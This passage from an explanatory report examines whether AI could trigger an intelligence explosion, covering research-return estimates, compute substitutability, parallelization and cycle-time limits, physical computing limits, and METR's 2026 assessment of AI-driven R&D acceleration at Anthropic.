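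Two weak feedback loops can combine into a strong one. Suppose that AI does all the research on both software and chips, and that the number of AI researchers is proportional to software quality multiplied by the amount of computing a dollar buys. Let *r* be 0.6 for software and 0.5 for chips, so that either loop would fade if it ran alone. Doubling the number of researchers eventually leads to 0.6 doublings of software quality and 0.5 doublings of computing per dollar. The values of *r* add up in this model, so the number of researchers then doubles 1.1 times. That is more than the one doubling that produced the gain, so growth accelerates.

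The high returns in chip research make even a little automation there valuable. If *r* for chips is near five, as in the Moore's law figures, and AI does only a twentieth of the work, chips might contribute about 0.25 to the total. Software would then need an *r* of 0.75 instead of 1. (The value of five counts spending on equipment as well as people, so the real contribution of extra labour would be smaller.)

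Davidson and colleagues ran what they call a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress. When AI fully automated software research and did 5 per cent of the work in other kinds of research, the simulation reached a singularity within six years. They also find that tasks which are hard to automate don't prevent this, as long as automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and his co-author Anton Korinek, add that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow research down. The simulation is good evidence that a low *r* for software doesn't rule out an explosion. It is much weaker evidence for the six-year timeline, which depends on growth equations holding at speeds that no economy has reached.

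### An experiment to measure *r*

More years of the same data wouldn't settle the value of *r*, because researchers, chips and software have all been growing together. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the return to research still needs to be measured outside such steady growth. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would at least improve the historical estimates.

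Ho and Whitfill argue that we would now learn more from experiments than from further statistical analysis. They suggest randomly giving researchers different amounts of computing power to see how much this affects the improvements they find. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If the methods usually do, researchers can make progress with small experiments, and the shortage of chips matters less.

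Measuring *r* directly would instead mean varying the number of researchers while holding the chips fixed. A company could ask several groups of AI agents to make a training method more efficient, giving each group the same computing budget for experiments. Some groups would have 100 agents and others 200 or 400. Comparing the early progress of large and small groups would give λ. A group of 200 should progress 2.6 times as fast as a group of 100 if λ is 1.40, and 1.6 times as fast if it is 0.70.

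Each group would then continue from its own best result, with the same number of agents and the same underlying model, so that no improvement could strengthen the research force. How quickly its progress slowed would give β. If β is 1.01, each doubling of efficiency should take a group about twice as long as the last. Dividing λ by β would give *r* for labour alone, the value a software-driven explosion depends on.

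The main difficulty is that an improvement found in small training runs might disappear in a large one, so the company would have to test the best methods at close to the scale of its largest models. Only a few companies have enough chips to do that, and they would have to divert those chips from building their next model.

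## Whether computing power and the time per cycle would hold the loop back

An explosion could stall even if the returns to research effort, *r*, looked high enough to sustain one. AI researchers would share the available chips for their experiments, so many of them might have to wait. The experiments also take time to run, however clever their designers are.

### How far researchers can replace chips

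Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily one input can replace another. For cars and drivers in a taxi company, it is close to zero, because each car needs one driver and a second driver in the same car brings in no extra fares. For workers and forklifts in a warehouse, it is higher, because many workers with few forklifts can move the same boxes as few workers with many forklifts.

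More exactly, σ is the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing power. If σ is 2, the company will use four times as much computing power per researcher. If σ is 0.5, it will use about 1.4 times as much, and if σ is zero, the ratio will stay the same. Inputs are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

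Whitfill and Wu built this into a model of AI research. Computing power for experiments, *K*, and research labour, *L*, combine into research effort, *F*:

*F* = [γ · *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ describes how much computing matters, and when σ is 1 the formula becomes *K*^γ · *L*^(1−γ). The table shows how research effort grows when a company adds researchers but no chips. It uses a value of 1 for today's effort and two-thirds for γ, roughly the share of OpenAI's research spending that goes to computing.

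| Researchers, compared with today | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 10 times | 1.00 | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.96 |
| 1,000 times | 1.00 | 1.50 | 10 | 126 |
| 1 million times | 1.00 | 1.50 | 100 | 111,556 |

If a company only doubles its number of researchers, the value of σ has little effect on research effort unless it is close to zero. But if the company multiplies that number by a million, the result depends almost entirely on σ. When σ is 0.5, for example, research effort cannot exceed one and a half times today's level, however many researchers there are.

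A ceiling like that would stop a software-driven explosion unless ideas got easier to find as software improved. But in that case a fixed team of people could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, chips don't impose a ceiling, and an explosion only needs *r* to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight of one-third, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates of *r* by three.

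### Two answers from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one year between 2014 and 2024 at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they could measure how much more computing power per employee the companies used in response.

Whitfill and Wu compared computing power per employee with relative prices and found that the companies responded very strongly, with an estimated σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). On this estimate, researchers can substitute for chips quite easily, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully or testing only the most promising ideas.

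But researchers may need experiments of a certain size, not just a certain amount of computing power. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so useful experiments may have to grow along with a company's largest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, using the number of experiments a company could do at close to the size of its largest training runs. If those runs become ten times larger, the company can do only a tenth as many of these experiments with the same chips.

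This reverses the result. Computing got cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if researchers couldn't do without these experiments. The second estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis.

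Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power that companies spent on research. They assumed it was always a third of what went into training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

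The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the results of this check as similar to the original results, but the difference is crucial for an explosion because 0.89 is below the threshold. They also point out that if raw computing power were the right measure, taking the size of training runs into account shouldn't have changed the answer, but doing so changed it completely.

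So the disagreement is the most useful result, because it shows that researchers need to find out whether small experiments can replace large ones. If a company could reliably predict how a method will work in its largest model from a run a thousandth of the size, it could do a thousand times as many useful experiments. A single gain of this kind wouldn't permanently remove the limit set by computing power, but AI systems that kept getting better at such predictions would have much the same effect as a growing supply of chips. Better training algorithms alone wouldn't help, since they make the experiments and the largest runs more efficient by the same factor.

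Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. They note that researchers can already predict some results from very small runs, and think that more research could plausibly improve these predictions. In a 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that a shortage of data, computing power or experiments could make an acceleration fizzle out, but that the evidence for any of these limits isn't overwhelming. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still leaves the question of experiments to future research.

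A company also needs chips to run its AI researchers and to train the next model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats these as separate possible bottlenecks, any of which could worsen as the others ease. The loop could therefore accelerate progress for a while and then weaken, for example if a company ran short of chips for experiments after a year.

### How many researchers can work at once

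More chips might not be enough, because some work has to be done in sequence. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) contrasts research with ordinary production. A company that doubles all its factories can make twice as many robots, but two teams that make the same discovery have achieved no more than one team would have. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

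Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots more cheaply. However many of today's engineers work on it, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before starting the next. An accurate computer simulation of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls tools like this parallelization technology, and he counts Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents as another example.

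AI research has the same problem in two forms. A training run is a long series of calculations, many of which need the results of earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs side by side but can't shorten each run indefinitely. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. They can't get around this by testing every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and storing them with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

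The limit on useful researchers can rise as tools improve, and Trammell argues that an explosion depends on how fast it rises. The growth equation that Chan and colleagues use gives a rough idea of the speed required. With their values, which make *r* about 1.4, each doubling of software quality doubles the number of AI researchers. Suppose there are already as many as can usefully work at once:

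- If the limit also doubles, progress accelerates just as it would without a limit.
- If the limit rises by between 65 and 100 per cent, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If the limit rises by exactly 65 per cent, growth is exponential, and if it rises by less, growth slows down.

Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell thinks it has usually risen quickly enough in the past, but the workforce has never doubled every few months, as it might with AI. He expects a large one-off rise in the limit when AI takes over from people, because copies of a model can share knowledge easily. That would help for a time, but progress would keep accelerating only if the limit kept rising afterwards.

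### Why cycle times matter more than the size of each gain

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth cannot be singular unless the generation time, the time for one full cycle of improvement, shrinks towards zero. This limit would remain even if researchers had plenty of chips and coordinated perfectly.

The usual growth equation doesn't show this because it treats feedback as instant, so that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. With the exponent *p* at 2, the level reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose instead that improvements come in yearly steps, and that each step adds the square of the present level. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. That is more than a three-millionfold rise in five years, but the level is still finite. It will be finite after fifty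 years too, because each of the fifty steps adds a finite amount. The same is true for any fixed cycle time, and for any cycle time that shrinks but can't fall below some minimum above zero.

Ord proves that growth in steps is singular if it meets two conditions, and only then:

- The cycle times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a limited period.
- The gains add up to an infinite total, so that the level eventually passes every finite value.

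Infinitely many cycles can fit into a finite time only if the cycle times shrink quickly enough. If the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n* years, the total is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … and grows without limit. Ten cycles take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4, so only a finite number fit before any given date. If the *n*th cycle takes 1/2^*n* years, the total is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … and never exceeds one year. Infinitely many cycles then fit into that year, as in Solomonoff's example of researchers who run on the computers they improve.

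The size of each gain hardly affects whether growth is singular. Ord compares a loop whose *n*th cycle multiplies the level *A* by 2^*A* and takes time 1/*n* with a loop whose *n*th cycle adds only 1/*n* and takes time 1/*n*^1.01. Only the second is singular. But if both start at a level of 1 and the times are in years, the second loop takes about a century to reach infinity, and its level has only tripled after about two years. By then the first loop's level is a number with 620 digits. Whether growth is singular is therefore a very poor guide to how much time people would have to react.

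### An explosion with a shortest possible cycle

Suppose each cycle doubles the level of AI, the first takes 24 months, and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before. The table compares this loop with an otherwise identical one that has a minimum cycle time of one month.

| Cycles completed | Level of AI | Month reached without a minimum | Month reached with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
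| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 7 | 128 | 47.63 | 48.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 47.99995 | 61.5 |

Without a minimum time per cycle, the level goes to infinity at month 48. A minimum prevents this, and the level settles into doubling every month. But it still passes a million only 13 and a half months later than it would without the minimum.

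Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time per cycle could get arbitrarily close to zero in practice. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, while improving the methods for a model's main training run takes months. An AI agent can improve its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, within seconds. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving system to favour the quickest returns, but Ord would reply that the quickest loops affect only a small part of the system. An agent that rewrites only its scaffold, and not the underlying model, will probably soon run out of useful changes.

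The most obvious limit for current AI is the length of training runs, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this limit by improving an existing model after its main training run, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how far either approach can go.

In their own example of an explosion, AI progress becomes ten times faster within 17 months because every improvement in software immediately strengthens the AI researchers. If the researchers instead improve only when a new model replaces them every three months, the tenfold speed-up takes 27 months, with the same starting pace and the same values of λ and β. At month 19, when the original equation reaches infinity, software under the three-month cycle is only about 25 times as good as at the start.

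Progress still wouldn't be slow if each cycle took three months. Four cycles in a year would raise the level of AI 16-fold if each doubled it, and 10,000-fold if each raised it tenfold. Longer cycles leave more time to inspect each model before it helps build the next, but they could also mean a larger jump between models.

### Four phases

If there is a shortest possible cycle and each cycle improves AI by the same proportion, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases:

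1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work, so cycles get shorter and the growth rate rises. Growth is super-exponential.
3. AI does all the work and cycles can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. AI approaches some ceiling on its ability, and growth slows until the curve levels off.

In this account, the explosion stops accelerating well before it reaches any limit. The equations for singular growth might describe the second phase well but not the growth after it.

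The account depends on each cycle improving AI by the same proportion. Ord considers this quite plausible, but his argument about cycle times gives no reason to expect it. If *r* is below 1 or chips run short, the gains will shrink with each cycle, and the third phase will slow down even without a ceiling. The minimum cycle time is therefore an additional limit.

### What a measured acceleration would show

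The two loops in the table grow identically for the first 46 months. Ord concludes from cases like this that whether growth is singular depends on the loop's whole future course. Measurements over a limited period therefore can't prove or rule out a singularity unless we already know which equation applies. Even if monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent, it could keep rising in the same way for ever without the level reaching infinity at any date.

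Ord still counts a measured *p* above 1 as some evidence for singular growth and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also want to know how *p* is changing and how far cycle times can fall. He thinks it would be extremely hard to predict what happens next if the values were close to the boundary, because measurements of AI ability are rough.

He adds that even a steady tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, since each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. The impossibility of infinite progress is therefore weak evidence that an explosion would be manageable.

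### What AI companies could measure

AI companies have, or could collect, most of the data that would settle these questions. To estimate σ properly, researchers need to know how much computing power each company used for experiments each year, rather than assuming it was always a third of the amount used for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also asks companies to report how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

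Ho and Whitfill proposed testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, that would be evidence for the first estimate of σ, and if they often don't, it would be evidence for the second.

Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ directly. Doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 20 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 30 per cent if σ is 2, and noise in the results could easily hide that difference. The trials would therefore have to change the number of researchers by much more than a factor of two. With a thousand times as many researchers, effort would be 1.5 times as great if σ is 0.5 and 126 times as great if σ is 2.

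AI agents make a trial of that size possible. Trammell suggests an experiment much like the one for measuring *r*, in which larger and larger groups of agents might try to make NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. Researchers could find the group size at which new agents start mostly repeating others' work, then improve the agents' coordination tools and test whether that size increases.

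Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report how long each generation takes, with separate figures for the main training run and the later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If cycles fell from twelve months to six and then to three, but stayed at three while AI took over more of the research, that would be evidence of a minimum cycle time. If they kept halving, the minimum would have to be shorter than three months.

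## Physical limits on computing and on the size of a mind

In the last of Ord's four phases, AI approaches a ceiling and its growth levels off. Some ceiling must exist, because every computer is a physical object that uses energy and needs time to move signals. The higher that ceiling is above today's machines, the later physics would stop an intelligence explosion.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

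In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvins) this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, where one joule is the energy needed to lift an apple by about a metre.

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains why erasing information must produce heat. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, so information cannot vanish. When a computer resets a bit and keeps no record of its old value, that information ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, also loses information, because three different pairs of inputs produce an output of 0. A NOT gate loses none, since flipping its output gives back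 the input.

Landauer's limit applies only to computers that erase information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps alone can carry out any computation, so in principle computing has no minimum energy per step. In practice, a reversible computer would still make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits.

### The ultimate laptop

Other limits apply to speed. Bremermann's limit, named after the mathematician Hans Bremermann, is usually given as *mc*²/*h* bits per second for a computer of mass *m*, where *c* is the speed of light and *h* is Planck's constant. That is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. The limit assumes that all the computer's mass is available as energy for computing. Critics objected that Bremermann had misread the relation between energy and time in quantum mechanics.

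Lloyd relied on a later theorem, under which a system with average energy *E* takes at least *h*/4*E* to change into a clearly different state. Every logical step needs such a change, so a computer can take at most 4*E*/*h* steps per second. For his one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop", the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 steps per second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure.

Nobody could build this laptop with any known technology. All its matter would have to become energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even with one error per ten billion steps, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off.

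Lloyd also calculated a limit of around 10^40 steps per second for a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores about one bit in each atomic nucleus. The H100, an AI chip that NVIDIA released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors. If a tenth of them switch in each clock cycle, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10^19 switches per second, nearly 70 doublings below Lloyd's figure. But if each of the 10^40 steps erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, over a million times the power that humanity uses. Heat would stop an ordinary computer long before it reached either speed limit.

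### Chips, brains and Landauer's floor

To compare chips with Landauer's limit, we need to know how many bits one arithmetic operation erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. The operation takes in two numbers and outputs one, which erases eight bits, and the steps in between erase a few more.

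The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody knows how many operations per second a computer would need to do the same work. Estimates range at least from 10^13 to 10^17. Davidson and colleagues put a lifetime of human learning at 10^24 operations, which is about 10^15 per second over thirty years.

| System | Joules per operation | Multiple of the floor |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip, 16-bit numbers | 7 × 10^-13 | 25 million |
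| AI chips in early 2025, round figure | 1 × 10^-13 | 3.5 million |
| Brain, at 10^13 operations per second | 2 × 10^-12 | 70 million |
| Brain, at 10^15 operations per second | 2 × 10^-14 | 700,000 |
| Brain, at 10^17 operations per second | 2 × 10^-16 | 7,000 |
| Landauer's floor, ten bits erased | 2.9 × 10^-20 | 1 |

The brain could be less efficient than an H100 or more than 3,000 times as efficient, so we can't tell from this comparison which uses energy more efficiently. But even on the estimate most favourable to the brain, it uses thousands of times more energy than Landauer's limit requires, so the physics of energy gives no reason to expect progress to stop at the human level.

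### How far silicon can still improve

Ordinary silicon will run out of room much sooner. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the best that CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's processors, could achieve. They added up two costs:

- Switching transistors. Each switch needs perhaps ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum to be reliable, and a 4-bit operation takes between 30 and 3,000 switches.
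- Charging the wires between transistors. This cost rises with the length of the wire and the square of the voltage. Spacing the wires further apart would lower it, but signals would then have further to travel.

The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. If a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, that is about 207 times as efficient as the H100, or 7.7 doublings. The estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five either way, so efficiency could double about five to ten times from the H100's level.

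Chips have already used up some of that room for improvement. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit performance of NVIDIA's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their power use doubled only about every 15 years, so operations per joule doubled about every 1.6 years. Ho and colleagues cite a slower pace of 2.7 years for 32-bit numbers. If progress since 2022 has been somewhere between the two, chips have used up about two of the 7.7 doublings and have five or six left. At these rates, they would reach the limit between about 2034 and 2043.

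The faster pace may not last that long. Chip designers have also gained speed by storing numbers in fewer bits, going from 16 down to 4, and Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that this can continue. Memory is also improving more slowly. Its size and bandwidth double only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At these rates, chips would be about 130 times faster at arithmetic after a decade, but only about eight times faster at fetching the numbers to work on. In Ho and colleagues' figures, reading one bit from a memory chip also takes about 30 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation.

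An older Epoch AI forecast, *Predicting GPU Performance*, predicts that progress in the graphics chips used for AI will end between roughly 2027 and 2035, when transistors can shrink no further. Dan Fu of Together AI, a company that sells AI computing, is more optimistic. According to the company's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that developers leave much of the capacity of today's chips unused, and that designing software and hardware together could bring another tenfold gain. That would add about three doublings without any change in the physics, but developers could make this gain only once.

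### Power stations and chip factories

Electricity may run short before silicon chips reach their physical limits. In early 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and suggested that this share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Genewein and colleagues reported in 2026 that investment in computing hardware was growing about 2.5-fold a year and computing per dollar about 1.5-fold. At those rates, the amount of computing would grow 3.75-fold a year. More efficient chips would hold the growth in electricity use to between 2.4-fold and 2.9-fold a year, so a hundredfold rise would take four or five years. AI would then be using at least a tenth of the world's electricity by about 2030, and its computing could grow only as fast as new power stations and better chips allowed.

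For now, chips cost far more than the electricity to run them. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100, which sold for 30,000 dollars in 2023, would use about 3,000 dollars of electricity over five years. If chips became free but no more efficient, computing would get only 11 times cheaper. Chip makers also can't print much bigger chips, because the largest are close to the maximum area that a printing machine can expose at once. So NVIDIA now joins two or more pieces of silicon to make one processor.

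Power and chip supply limit how fast computing can grow more than how far it can grow, because people or machines could build more power stations and factories with enough time. Davidson and colleagues estimated the room for growth in each direction in what they call a rough research note. The table converts their figures to doublings.

| Source of growth | Room | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon chips, from the H100 | about 200-fold | 7.7 |
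| All non-reversible chips, down to Landauer's floor | 3 million-fold | 21.5 |
| AI's share of today's electricity | 100-fold | 6.6 |
| Solar power on Earth | a further 3,000-fold | 11.6 |
| Solar power in space | a further billionfold | 30 |
| Software | 10 trillion-fold | 43 |

The last row matters most for a software-driven explosion, and it is the least certain. Davidson and colleagues assumed that training a future model would take 10^29 operations, 100,000 times as many as a human lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would then give about 17 doublings. They judged that data and algorithms better than the brain's could add another 13 to 40. No physical law supports that judgement, but 17 doublings would already be twice as many as Chan and colleagues need for their tenfold speed-up in 17 months.

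### How signal delay limits the size of a mind

More chips and more power also take up more space. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). It takes about 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth along the surface, and about 100 through glass fibre.

Nerve fibres carry signals far more slowly, at roughly 1 to 100 metres per second, so a signal takes between 1.5 and 150 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. A computer the size of the planet could therefore exchange signals between its most distant parts about as quickly as a human brain does.

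The difference is in how many steps each part can complete while a signal crosses the system. Lloyd measures this by dividing the time a signal needs to cross a computer by the time one step takes. The table gives the same ratio, using the H100's clock of 1.83 billion cycles per second and a neuron that fires 200 times per second. The machine figures assume that signals travel at the speed of light in empty space, but real signals are slower.

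| System | Distance | Delay one way | Steps during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI chip | 3 cm | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.2 |
| Human brain | 15 cm | 1.5 to 150 milliseconds | 0.3 to 30 |
| Large data centre | 300 m | 1 microsecond | 1,800 |
| Planet-wide computer | 20,000 km | 67 milliseconds | 120 million |

A neuron fires at most a few dozen times while a signal crosses the brain, whereas a chip in a planet-wide computer would go through 120 million cycles while a signal crossed the planet. A line of thought that needed both sides of the planet at every step could make only about seven round trips per second, however fast the chips were, compared with half a million within a data centre.

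Communication delays matter more the faster a system thinks. For an AI system that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, a signal's round trip to the far side of the Earth would be like a wait of more than two minutes for a person. At a million times human speed, it would be like a day and a half. Systems on opposite sides of the Earth would work more like colleagues who write to each other than like halves of one brain. Most of the thinking would have to happen within single data centres, which would send each other their conclusions rather than every thought.

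This somewhat supports Evans and colleagues' view that an explosion would produce many minds, but it doesn't rule out a single actor. Copies of one model on different continents could follow the same plan without constant contact, and a slow planetary process could still set the goals for fast local ones. Companies already work this way when a board meets monthly and the staff decide everything else. Delay rules out a planetary mind that is both tightly joined and fast, but it doesn't determine how tightly a group must be joined to count as one mind.

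Packing a computer's parts into a smaller space would reduce the signal delay between them but concentrate the heat. Lloyd found that only a computer compressed into a black hole would be small enough for a signal to cross it in about the time it takes to perform a single step.

### A ceiling can be high

Thorstad counts physical laws and finite resources among his reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. These limits do rule out endless growth, but they don't imply that growth must stop soon. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems. The brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food, but a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. With chips as efficient as the brain, it could do the work of 50 million people.

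The ultimate limits don't give much support to the idea of an explosion either. In his paper for Forethought, Ord lists several limits that AI could reach first, including the best that silicon or neural networks can do and gaps in the training data. An explosion might also stall because of a weakness in the AI system that started it.

Physical limits also apply to the number of operations, so their effect on ability depends on how much ability each doubling of computing adds. Five or six doublings from better silicon and nearly seven from electricity make about 12, or 4,000 times as much computing. If ability rose in proportion, that would be an enormous change. But if each tenfold increase in computing adds only one point of ability, as in the example used for Thorstad's argument, a system that starts at 10 points would end below 14. If better software provides all 43 possible doublings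 as well, the system could reach about 27 points.

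## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

An intelligence explosion would have to start with AI speeding up AI research. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which let METR examine its internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on open-ended work may be slower.

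METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They studied benchmark scores, training records, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees, but they didn't try the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

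Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He argued in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details could show other companies how to go faster. Outsiders can therefore examine only part of METR's case, though the missing evidence may not be decisive, because METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

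### A steeper line on a benchmark index

The public part of the case depends mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

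The interval covers errors in each model's score but not the uncertainty from the choice of models, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The same problem of scale makes progress in chess look very different when measured by ratings than by odds of winning. Suppose an index rises by 10 points in one year and 19 in the next. The rate of progress seems to have nearly doubled. But if points higher on the scale represent only 60 per cent as much improvement as those lower down, the second year's gain equals 11.4 of the earlier points, and progress has sped up by only 14 per cent.

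METR's estimate also falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In the first case, some of the apparent acceleration comes from the low starting scores.

A steeper line could also come from a single jump. An index that used to gain 10 points a year might gain 19 in one year because an unusually good model added 9 points at once, then return to its old pace. Scores from later models can show whether the change lasted, and METR had benchmark scores for several models that Anthropic has never released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, training runs for three of them ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October.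 Including new unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9 from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, and made a lasting change more plausible.

Those dates also bear on Ord's question about how short a cycle of improvement can get. Three runs ended within about four months, so new models can follow each other quickly. But the dates don't show how long each run took, or whether Anthropic trained each model from scratch or improved an existing one.

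### What caused the change

METR is confident that the growth of Anthropic's computing power for training didn't speed up, and so can't explain the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress rose by 90 per cent and AI caused 80 per cent of that rise, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

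Anthropic's researchers don't agree on the cause. In Brinsa's account of the interviews, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both explanations could be true, since new employees can also use AI, but this makes it hard to say how much slower the company would be without AI.

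Another explanation is that developers found a better way to train models. Epoch AI studied whether AI progress has accelerated and found that reasoning models made a one-off jump in performance, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But developers were already moving to reasoning models during METR's baseline period, so this explains the later rise only if the new training method kept producing larger gains after October 2025.

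The estimates from staff are much higher. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount, since a programmer who writes an experiment in ten minutes may still wait a week for its result.

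METR has criticized such estimates before. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Controlled trials can underestimate the gains from AI, whereas self-reports can exaggerate them. In February, METR (2026) described a trial with 57 software developers in which the people and tasks that dropped out may have been the ones AI speeds up most, so the trial could have missed the largest gains.

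Counts of code seem more objective. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good and concise as the old, the increase still implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, but others at METR disagree.

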